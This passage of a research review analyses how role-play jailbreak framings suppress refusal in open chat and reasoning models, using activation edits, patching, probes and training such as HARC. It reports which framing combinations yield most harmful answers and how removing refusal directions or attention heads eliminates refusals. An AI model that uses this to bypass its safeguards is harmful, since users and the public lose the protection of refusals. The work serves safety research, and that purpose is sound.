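Harmfulness retention would be fairly high even if the model had stopped treating the request as harmful, because the score covers the states at words that differ between the harmful and harmless requests. Causal masking also prevents the closing instructions from changing the request's states, since the instructions come after the request. The persona and the opening of the scenario come before the request and could have changed its states, so the high retention does show that they changed the difference between the two requests' states relatively little.

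Low refusal transfer could also arise because a request that makes up a small part of a long prompt may have less effect on the states at the template tokens, whatever its topic. Comparing two harmless requests on different topics, with and without the same framing, would show how much of the fall in transfer is unrelated to harm.

Most of the fall in refusal transfer also happens without any change in behaviour. On AdvBench, framing lowered Llama's refusal transfer from 1 to 0.30 for requests that it still refused, and to 0.14 for requests that it no longer refused. Only the difference between 0.30 and 0.14 is associated with the change in behaviour, and it may have other causes because the two groups contain different requests.

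The score is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, so it could also fall because harmless requests start to look more harmful. This is plausible with these framings, since the study's judge classed 31.4 percent of Llama's answers as harmful when the simulated-attack scenario and closing instructions surrounded harmless requests. Reporting the two averages separately would show which one moved.

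### Eight combinations of persona, scenario and closing instructions

Chowdhury and colleagues tested every combination of the three parts of a framing on 457 requests, with the same system text throughout, to find out which parts matter. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B over both benchmarks and all four framings.

| Parts around the harmful request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
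|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

No part does much alone, but any two together do a lot. If $H$ is the rate of harmful answers, $S$ the scenario and $C$ the closing instructions, the interaction between the last two is

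$$[H(S,C) - H(C)] - [H(S) - H(\text{none})] = 39.4 - 5.4 = 34.0.$$

The scenario therefore adds 34 points more with the closing instructions than without them. When all four prompts include the persona, this difference is 29.3 − 32.8 = −3.5 points. Including Qwen3-14B changes the two differences to 35.0 and −9.2 points.

A simple threshold would produce both signs. Suppose the request creates a refusal signal of 2.5, each part of the framing subtracts 1, and the model refuses if the remaining signal is above 1. With one part, the signal is 1.5 and the model still refuses. With two, it is 0.5 and the model complies, so adding a third doesn't change the answer. The parts interact in their effect on the answer even though each one lowers the signal by a fixed amount.

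These interactions depend heavily on the labels. The judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain. If any of those, or any answers labelled neither harmful nor a refusal, could be mislabelled, the interaction without a persona could be anywhere from −10.2 to 64.4 points. The main effects depend less on the labels. Under the same assumption, adding the scenario to the closing instructions would still raise harmful answers by at least 9.9 points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario would raise them by at least 17.9.

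Prompts that combined a persona with a scenario were refused almost as often as prompts that combined a scenario with closing instructions, but the rate of harmful answers was 15 points higher for the second pair. Refusal rates alone would have hidden this difference. Closing instructions that specify the form of the answer may help the model write something usable once it has stopped refusing.

### Restoring refusal at the template tokens

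Chowdhury and colleagues then left the framed prompt as it was and edited only the template tokens, at one layer. Their "repair" adds back what the framing had taken from the difference between harmful and harmless requests:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\,(r - \delta),$$

where $h_t$ is the state at template token $t$ and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. In the two-number example, $r - \delta$ is (4, 0) − (1, 2), or (3, −2).

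With the repair applied at the best layer and strength for each framing, Llama refused every AdvBench request that it had stopped refusing under that framing. Gemma refused at least 92 percent of such requests and Qwen2.5 at least 71 percent. In Qwen3, the repair raised refusal by 99 points in the simulated-attack framing and 100 in the historical one, but by only 0.2 in the military one. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, on the same requests that supplied $r$ and $\delta$.

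The opposite test started from unframed harmful requests and subtracted the part of each template state that lay along $r$. At its most effective, this stopped at least 92 percent of AdvBench refusals in Llama and Qwen2.5, 65 to 76 percent in Gemma, and almost none in Qwen3. But the strongest results came at strengths of 2 to 3. A strength of 1 removes the component, while a strength of 2 reverses it, moving the state equally far to the harmless side. The test therefore shows that pushing the states at the template tokens away from refusal can prevent it, but not that refusal needs the component.

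A more careful experiment targeted one part of the framing at a time. The edit moved the template states towards their average when that part was absent, at a strength of 2 to 4. It was chosen on one set of requests and tested on 258 others. Earlier analyses of Llama had used at least 230 of those 258 and could have influenced the choice of layers to consider, so the test isn't fully independent. The table gives the change in harmful answers, in percentage points, averaged over two framings and two layers.

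| Part the edit targets | Other parts in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Closing instructions | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Scenario | Persona, closing instructions | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
| Closing instructions | Scenario | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Closing instructions | Persona, scenario | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |
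| Persona | Scenario, closing instructions | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

The edits reduced harmful answers in every model when the prompt had no persona, but mostly did little outside Gemma when it had one. The same edit could also work in one framing and fail in another. At layer 12 of Llama, for example, the edit for closing instructions lowered harmful answers by 39.5 points in the simulated-attack framing but raised them by 3.5 points in the military one.

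The scenario edit also made the models refuse harmless requests more often, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. It may therefore push them towards refusal in general, as well as undoing the scenario's effect.

### Swapping a few components in Llama

Copying outputs from a matched run avoids having to choose a strength. Chowdhury and colleagues ran each harmful request through Llama-3.1-8B with and without one part of the simulated-attack framing. They then copied the outputs of selected attention heads or an MLP block from the run without that part into the run with it, at the four template tokens that open the assistant's turn. The prompts had no persona. The last column gives the result of copying in the opposite direction, on 258 requests in each case.

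| Outputs copied | Part of the framing that differs | Change in harmful answers | Change with the copy reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads, layer 15 | Scenario | −56.2 | +20.5 |
| MLP, layer 10 | Closing instructions | −33.3 | +10.9 |
| Three heads, layer 12 | Closing instructions | −29.5 | +1.2 |

Unlike the scenario edit, these swaps changed the refusal rate on harmless requests by less than one point. But this is weak evidence that the model stayed useful, because 57 percent of its answers to harmless requests in this framing were already incoherent, repetitive or irrelevant.

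In a smaller test on 32 requests, replacing the outputs of both the MLP and the heads for closing instructions cut harmful answers by 53.1 points (17 requests). Replacing only the MLP outputs cut them by 40.6 points (13 requests), and replacing only the head outputs cut them by 34.4 points (11 requests). The joint reduction is well below the sum of the separate ones, so the effects of the two replacements partly overlap. The sample is small, and replacing the head outputs as well as the MLP outputs prevented only four more harmful answers.

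The MLP comes two layers before the heads, so it might act through them. But the reduction stayed at 40.6 points when the experimenters replaced the MLP's output and held the heads at their original outputs, so the result does not support the idea that the MLP acts through those heads.

The swaps hint at when information reaches the template tokens. An MLP works on one position at a time, so its output at a template token can reflect the closing instructions only if attention has already moved information about them to that token. Some of that information must therefore have arrived by layer 10. The heads that matter for the scenario are at layer 15, but they may be attending to other template tokens rather than the scenario itself.

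No one checked a representative sample of the labels by hand, but the reductions in the table would remain even if a fair number of labels were wrong. Each reduction is based on 516 labels. At least 145 of these would have to change to erase the effect of the scenario heads, 86 for the MLP and 76 for the heads in layer 12.

### A spread-out cause with a few points of control

Together, the combinations and the edits suggest that the distributed and localised hypotheses concern different questions. The cause of compliance is spread over the prompt, since most of the compliance requires at least two parts of the framing, usually in different places. Yet a change at a few template tokens can restore refusal. Similarly, in the threshold example, three separate parts of the text lower the signal to −0.5, and the model still complies if any one of them is removed, but adding 2 to the total restores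 refusal.

This reading has a gap because Chowdhury and colleagues made edits only at template tokens. An edit to the request or the scenario at an earlier layer might restore refusal just as well, since attention would carry the change forward. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, a single-position swap just after the harmful phrase caused more refusals than one at the final position. The template tokens are therefore an effective place to intervene, but they may not be the only one or the best.

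The weak results with a persona present also suggest that the template edits don't reproduce the framing's full effect. Deleting the closing instructions from the text of a full framing lowers harmful answers by about 30 points on average, but the matching edit at the template tokens changed them by between −10.4 and +2.6 points. The comparison is rough because the averages cover different models, requests and framings. The closing instructions may also affect the answer directly, since each answer token can attend to them, or an average direction may fit individual requests badly.

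Copying outputs in the reverse direction, from a run with the closing instructions into a run without them, barely increased harmful answers. This also suggests that the selected heads and MLP can help restore a refusal, but that compliance depends on other positions too, or on other components at the same positions.

Refusal transfer is also a poor guide to whether a model will refuse a particular prompt, which the averages hide. Llama's score was 0.26 for AdvBench requests that it stopped refusing in the historical framing, but 0.15 for the five that it still refused in the military one, so no single cut-off would separate refusals from answers across framings. Chowdhury and colleagues also did not show that their swaps work by restoring the difference that refusal transfer measures.

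The researchers devised the four framings, but the pattern also appears with other prompts and in a larger model. On 50 AdvBench requests per model, automatically generated role-play prompts succeeded 46 to 62 percent of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma and Qwen2.5. In the successful cases, harmfulness retention was between 0.88 and 0.94 and refusal transfer between 0.05 and 0.09, averaged over all layers. In Llama-3.1-70B, the simulated-attack framing raised the share of harmful answers from 2.5 to 34.2 percent. For the requests that changed from refusal to a harmful answer, harmfulness retention was 0.74 and refusal transfer was 0.07.

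It is less clear what the influential components respond to. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the scenario heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it. Copying the heads' outputs from "carry out" prompts into "analyse" prompts lowered harmful answers by 44 to 59 points. But copying between two wordings of "analyse" also lowered them by 12.5 points in one case and raised them by 25 in another, so the heads are sensitive to differences in wording that this distinction does not explain.

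### Persona as a direction

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* studies persona without a role-play framing. It computes a direction for a compliant persona from system prompts that ask the model to be compliant or the opposite. Adding this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B cut refusals of harmful requests from 97.4 to 1.6 percent, but more than half of the resulting answers were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, and only 42 percent counted as compliance.

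The main evidence in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* is that removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought refusal back to 96.8 percent, while removing a random direction did not. But the experiment had added the persona direction at that same layer just before, so the removal mostly cancelled the edit. Removing it at layer 22, after two more layers had processed the change, is a better test, and it restored refusal to 85.9 percent. Removing it at layer 24 restored refusal to only 49.8 percent, presumably because the persona had already affected other parts of the state.

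Adding a refusal direction at layer 14 failed to overcome the persona, but adding it at layer 22 raised refusal to 42.8 percent. This supports the idea that a persona can suppress refusal late in the computation, after the model has detected harm. The edits covered the whole sequence, so they do not show at which positions the suppression happens.

Persona and refusal also look like separate signals in other work. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined how safety training changed Llama 3 8B. They found one dominant direction for refusal and several smaller directions, including some for role-play and hypothetical narrative, that could strengthen or weaken refusal. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation in which Qwen played a broker who helps with insider trading, and its hidden states moved away from its usual assistant persona.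 When the experimenters limited that movement, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legitimate alternatives. This single example suggests that a model can play a role and still refuse.

### HARC: an independent measurement and a training method

Chua and colleagues provide the closest independent check on the split between request and template tokens. They took a harmfulness direction from the last request token and a refusal direction from a template token, then measured both on successful jailbreaks. One set of jailbreaks used DAN ("do anything now") persona prompts. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, these prompts activated the harmfulness direction but suppressed the refusal direction, as the safety-relay account predicts.

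PAIR prompts did the reverse, suppressing harmfulness while activating refusal, and CodeAttack prompts activated neither. The pattern Chowdhury and colleagues describe therefore seems specific to role-play jailbreaks.

The pattern is also less clear in Qwen-2.5-7B, where Chua and colleagues found that DAN prompts succeeded despite moderate to high values on both directions. Chowdhury and colleagues found very low refusal transfer in the same model. These results may be compatible, because Chua and colleagues did not put harmless requests in the DAN framing. If DAN's text activates the refusal direction whatever the request, values on that direction could be high even if they differ little between harmful and harmless requests.

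If such jailbreaks work by separating harmfulness from refusal, training might make them harder to separate. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models with a method they call HARC, for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling. For a harmful prompt, it penalises

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine similarity between the last request token's state and the harmfulness direction, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the template token and the refusal direction, and $m$ is 0.5. A persona prompt with values of 0.6 and 0.1 would have a penalty of 0 + 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal signal. Harmless prompts incur a penalty when either value is positive. A similar term covers the first 32 tokens of the answer, and the training also includes ordinary examples of refusal.

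HARC lowered the average harmfulness score over four attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen. For DeepInception, which sets the request in a fictional scenario, the score fell to 0.010 in both models. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also fell. After training, DAN prompts activated both directions in Llama much as plain harmful requests do, but the evaluation did not include DAN, so it does not show how often those prompts still succeed.

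The study also trained versions with the coupling at only one place. The table gives average harmfulness over three attacks, excluding DeepInception.

| Coupling applied at | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither place | 0.233 | 0.400 |
| Prompt only | 0.120 | 0.147 |
| Answer only | 0.113 | 0.217 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.120 | 0.173 |

In Llama, coupling the harm and refusal directions during the answer worked about as well as coupling them in the prompt, so linking them at the end of the prompt is useful but isn't the only way to make a model refuse. The training changes weights that the model uses at every position, so its success doesn't show that refusal depends on the two prompt positions in the formula. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was also enough to break the link between harm and refusal.

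## Models that reason before they answer

In most of the experiments so far, the first word after the prompt was also the first word of the answer. A reasoning model first works through the request in a reasoning trace, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long. A few template tokens then close the trace, and the answer begins. At the final prompt position, the model therefore predicts the first word of the trace, usually "Okay" or "Alright", which can precede either a refusal or a harmful answer.

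The model usually samples each token from its predicted probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many traces. Under causal masking, the prompt's hidden states are the same in every run. If a model refuses a request in one run and answers it in another, the difference must come from the tokens it sampled, and the prompt's states can only affect how likely each outcome is.

### Fixing the trace and resampling the answer

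Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured how much the trace matters in four open models. Three learned to reason through distillation, which means imitating a larger model's output. These were Qwen3-8B and two DeepSeek models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-Llama and R1-Qwen below). The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning, including training to reason about safety rules.

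For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, the researchers generated five reasoning traces and five answers from each. A language model scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing help), and the researchers used the standard deviation to measure how much the scores varied. If a prompt had two traces, one always followed by a refusal and the other always by full compliance, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across all the answers but 0 among the answers from each trace.

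| Model | Average score | Standard deviation for a prompt | Standard deviation for a fixed trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Qwen | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace roughly halved the variation in the DeepSeek models and nearly eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B. Part of the reduction comes from sample size, because a standard deviation computed from 5 answers tends to be smaller than one computed from 25. If a model fully complied with a prompt 10 percent of the time regardless of the trace, the standard deviation would average about 0.17 with 5 answers and 0.28 with 25. The reduction in Qwen3-8B is therefore weak evidence by itself.

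Results for individual prompts are more convincing, and for some prompts the reasoning trace clearly determines whether the model refuses. When asked about identity theft, R1-Llama refused in all ten answers sampled from each of three traces and complied in all ten from each of the other two.

GPT-OSS-20B's answers varied little between reasoning traces. This could mean that the prompt determines most outcomes before the model starts to reason, but Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model could also reach the same decision during every trace.

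### The first sentence of the trace

To find where in the trace the outcome is settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each point. They ran this test on R1-Llama and GPT-OSS-20B, with 32 prompts per model for which the outcome depended almost entirely on the trace.

In R1-Llama, the outcome often stopped varying after the first sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it settled more gradually. The models differ in size as well as training, so distillation may not explain the difference.

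Small differences in the opening sentence could reverse R1-Llama's decision. For the identity theft request, an opening that began "someone is asking me" scored an average of 0.00 over 15 runs, while one that began "I'm trying to figure out" scored 0.98. The same openings scored 0.13 and 1.00 in R1-Qwen, which learned from the same larger model. In the examples the paper lists, every opening that described someone asking for the material averaged 0.07 or less in R1-Llama, while first-person openings were less predictable.

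For these prompts, whether R1-Llama refuses depends on which of several likely sentences it happens to write first. Neither the final prompt position nor the end of the trace determines this. The experiment covered only prompts where the trace makes a difference, so it does not show how common such prompts are.

### How often the prompt settles the outcome

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, give a better idea of how often reasoning changes the outcome. They ran each prompt on each model 32 times with reasoning on and 32 times with it off, then compared the usual outcomes. The usual outcome was the same for between 70 and 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless.

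A probe trained on the last-layer hidden state at the first token of the reasoning trace could also predict refusal. In Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, it scored a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one 84 to 95 percent of the time. A probe given only the token itself did little better than chance, so the information came from the hidden state, not the choice of word.

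Probes along the prompt predicted the outcome poorly until near the end, where their accuracy rose sharply. This resembles the pattern in ordinary chat models, but Ri and colleagues appear to have left the chat template out of this comparison, so it does not show how much the template tokens contribute.

They conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20 percent of the trace. Their main evidence is that answers sampled from a trace cut off at that point nearly always agreed with each other. This does not rule out a later change, since all the answers could be refusals after 20 percent of the trace and harmful after 60 percent. Their analysis of single sentences is more direct. Only 15 to 34 percent of traces switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and 71 to 92 percent of those switches had no significant effect on the answer.

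These results are compatible with GPT-OSS-20B's gradual pattern, because Yamaguchi and colleagues had selected the prompts on which that model's reasoning mattered most. Later reasoning can also add information in other models. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) found that probes on s1.1-7B predicted the safety of the answer better as they were given more of the reasoning trace.

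### A drop at the end of the trace

Hidden states inside the reasoning trace suggest a different place where refusal could fail. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from helpful answers to harmless ones. The probe used the last layer's hidden state at the final template token after the trace, just before the answer, and was over 95 percent accurate on new examples.

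Yin and colleagues then applied the probe to every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace. In models that often answered harmful requests, including R1-Llama and R1-Qwen, the refusal score rose, stayed high through most of the trace and fell abruptly at the closing template tokens, a drop they call the refusal cliff. Models with better safety training, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop. Scores during the trace were similarly high in both groups, which they take as a sign that the models that often answered harmful requests still recognise the harm and intend to refuse.

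The high scores are hard to interpret. The probe's refusal examples were all harmful and its other examples were all harmless, so it may respond to a harmful topic as much as to a coming refusal. Like Doda's probes, it was also trained at only one position. The low score at the end is more reliable, but a working refusal probe should give a low score just before the answer if the model is about to comply.

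Yin and colleagues next looked for attention heads that cause the drop. They ran the probe on each head's output separately at the closing tokens and ranked the heads by score. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed the score strongly away from refusal. Removing the strongest 3 percent, which would be about 30 of R1-Llama's 1,024 heads, reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10 percent. Before the removal, R1-Llama gave harmful answers to 32.0 percent of the requests in one test set and 19.0 percent in another.

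These heads affect refusal, but removing them throughout the sequence does not show that they act at the closing tokens. The removal could also change what the model writes in its reasoning trace. The paper reports no comparison with removing random heads, and no refusal rate on harmless requests after the removal.

In another test, Yin and colleagues cut the trace short and inserted the closing tokens early. The drop became smaller and the models refused more often. The full drop therefore depends on the reasoning before the closing tokens as well as on the tokens themselves.

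### A drop at the start of the trace

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) place the failure at the other end of the trace. They compared R1-Llama, R1-Qwen and a 14-billion-parameter relative with ordinary chat models from the same families. They derived refusal directions from attention heads in the chat models and measured how strongly each model's hidden states aligned with them, averaged over all layers.

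On harmful requests, the chat and reasoning models had partly similar scores while processing the prompt. At the first generated token, the chat models' scores stayed high while the reasoning models' scores dropped. Relative to the average size of the scores, the gap widened by 189 percent for R1-Llama, 100 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model and 20 percent for R1-Qwen.

The drop may partly reflect the choice of first word. A chat model that refuses usually begins with "I" or "Sorry", while the reasoning models nearly always begin with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refuse. R1-Llama's score also dropped at this point on harmless requests. A low score at the first token therefore does not mean the model will comply.

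The interventions give stronger evidence that this position matters. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, starting the trace with the word "Safety" cut harmful answers from 37.4 to 4.5 percent in R1-Llama and from 49.2 to 20.1 percent in R1-Qwen. Adding the refusal directions at the first generated token lowered the rates similarly, to 7.4 and 15.0 percent. Changing one position can thus prevent many harmful answers, but this does not prove that the earlier drop caused them. Replacing "Okay" with an unusual but neutral word would help separate the effect of safety from the effect of changing the model's usual opening.

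### One learned token in two places

*First Token Matters* then replaced the word with a learned token called SafeToken, which is a vector of 4,096 numbers in R1-Llama. Training on 1,000 examples changed only this vector. Yang, Yu and colleagues tested it at the start of the trace and trained a second one, with the same data and settings, for the front of the user's prompt. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

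| Model and test set | No learned token | Token at front of prompt | Token at start of trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama, StrongREJECT | 37.3% | 41.9% | 2.2% |
| R1-Llama, AdvBench | 35.0% | 37.9% | 0.6% |
| R1-Qwen, StrongREJECT | 49.2% | 64.9% | 4.8% |
| R1-Qwen, AdvBench | 50.3% | 56.4% | 2.5% |

Only the token at the front can influence the states over the request. Yet the token at the start of the trace works far better, which suggests that these models already represent enough about the harm by the end of the prompt but have trouble using it.

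But the front token left the models slightly worse than no token, so its training may have failed. The settings may have suited the other placement better. Unlike the front token, the token at the start of the trace also displaces "Okay" as the first word. A learned token just before the template tokens would be a closer comparison, since it would come near the end of the prompt without replacing the first word of the trace.

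The learned token also increased refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, from 5.2 to 11.6 percent in R1-Llama and from 13.2 to 37.2 percent in R1-Qwen. Ri and colleagues found a similar effect with a short safety statement at the start of the trace. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, the statement cut compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6 to 30.7 percent but raised refusals of harmless ones from 21.2 to 49.1 percent. Interventions at this position may therefore push a model towards refusal in general instead of helping it use the information it has about a request.

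### Whether the results conflict

The studies by Yamaguchi, by Yin and by Yang, Yu and their colleagues measured different things and locate refusal in different places. Differences between models cannot explain the disagreement, because all the studies include R1-Llama and R1-Qwen.

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured when the choice of words settles the outcome. If the first sentence of a trace leads to compliance in every run, the outcome was settled before any drop at the closing tokens. The drop may still be necessary, because removing heads that act there could prevent the model from carrying out a decision it has already made.

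The two studies of hidden states are harder to reconcile. Yin and colleagues found high refusal scores during the trace, while *First Token Matters* found a collapse at the trace's first token. Yin and colleagues' probe may mainly track harmful content, which stays in the context throughout the trace. They also rescaled every sequence to the same length, which could hide a brief drop at one token. The directions in *First Token Matters* come from chat models' refusals and may partly track the words that open them.

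A low score at the first token is also compatible with Ri and colleagues' finding that this token predicts the outcome. Suppose a chat model scores 10 there, while a reasoning model scores 2 on requests it will refuse and 1 on requests it will answer. Both of the reasoning model's scores are low, but the difference between them still predicts whether it will refuse.

Ri and colleagues found that hidden states for eventual refusals and eventual answers were well separated at the start and end of the reasoning trace, but less so in the middle. If both kinds of trace discuss the same harmful topic in the middle, a harm-sensitive probe would give both high scores and hardly tell them apart.

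Patching could test these explanations. An experimenter could take two traces from the same prompt, one leading to refusal and one to compliance, and swap their hidden states at the first token, in the middle or at the closing tokens. The prompt's states would be identical in both runs, so any effect would have to come from the trace.

### Refusal directions and the written trace

Arditi and colleagues eliminated most refusals in ordinary chat models by removing a single direction taken from a template token. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also works in R1-Llama, on 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They took a direction from the end of the prompt and used it to push hidden states away from refusal at every position in one layer.

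| Hidden states | Reasoning trace | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Pushed away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Rewritten during the push | 94% |
| Unchanged | Taken from the pushed runs | 48% |

The original trace seems to help preserve refusal, since compliance was higher without it. A rewritten trace can also cause compliance after the experimenters stop editing the hidden states, so some of the information that controls refusal is in the words of the trace, which the model reads as it writes the answer. An experiment that changes the prompt's states and lets the model write a new trace combines the effects of the changed states and the new words.

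Yamaguchi and colleagues compared directions taken from the template tokens at the end of the prompt with directions averaged over the reasoning trace. They removed each direction at all positions and layers. The table gives the average score, from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance, on 24 requests that all four models normally refused.

| Model | End-of-prompt direction removed | Trace direction removed |
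|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama | 0.294 | 0.888 |
| R1-Qwen | 0.819 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.604 | 0.498 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.562 | 0.519 |

The end of the prompt still provides a useful refusal direction in most of these models, though removing that direction works less reliably than in chat models. The edits also lowered performance on harmless reasoning tests, typically by 5 to 30 percent.

The result for GPT-OSS-20B is in doubt. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that removing an end-of-prompt direction turned only 4 percent of that model's refusals into coherent compliance. Removing a direction taken from the last token of the reasoning trace changed none of them. Removing a direction averaged over the trace eliminated 88 percent of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. The two studies used different requests and scoring, and Yamaguchi and colleagues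 chose the layer partly by how well it worked on some of their test prompts. In the larger GPT-OSS-120B, *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* found separate directions for harmfulness, refusal and a mismatch between the prompt and the reasoning.

### What carries over from chat models

The end of the prompt is still a good place to predict refusal, and the refusal signal can still change sharply at template tokens. The template tokens that close a reasoning trace resemble the assistant headers that Zhang and colleagues inserted into unfinished answers, since both come just before the model has to commit to an answer. But in a reasoning model, a strong signal at the end of the prompt does not mean a refusal comes next, so first-word scores taken there are of little use.

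Researchers have not tested most of the finer claims about position. None of these studies swapped states between single request tokens, template tokens and trace tokens, so there is no reasoning-model equivalent of the patching maps for Llama 2. They also used open models, mostly with 20 billion parameters or fewer.

The role-play results need retesting too, since Chowdhury and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B with its reasoning turned off. A role-play prompt might work on a reasoning model by making the reasoning trace more likely to open in the first person, for example with "I need to write the briefing". An experimenter could test this by keeping the role-play prompt and forcing the trace to begin with "someone is asking me". If refusal returned, the prompt would have worked largely by changing the trace's first sentence.
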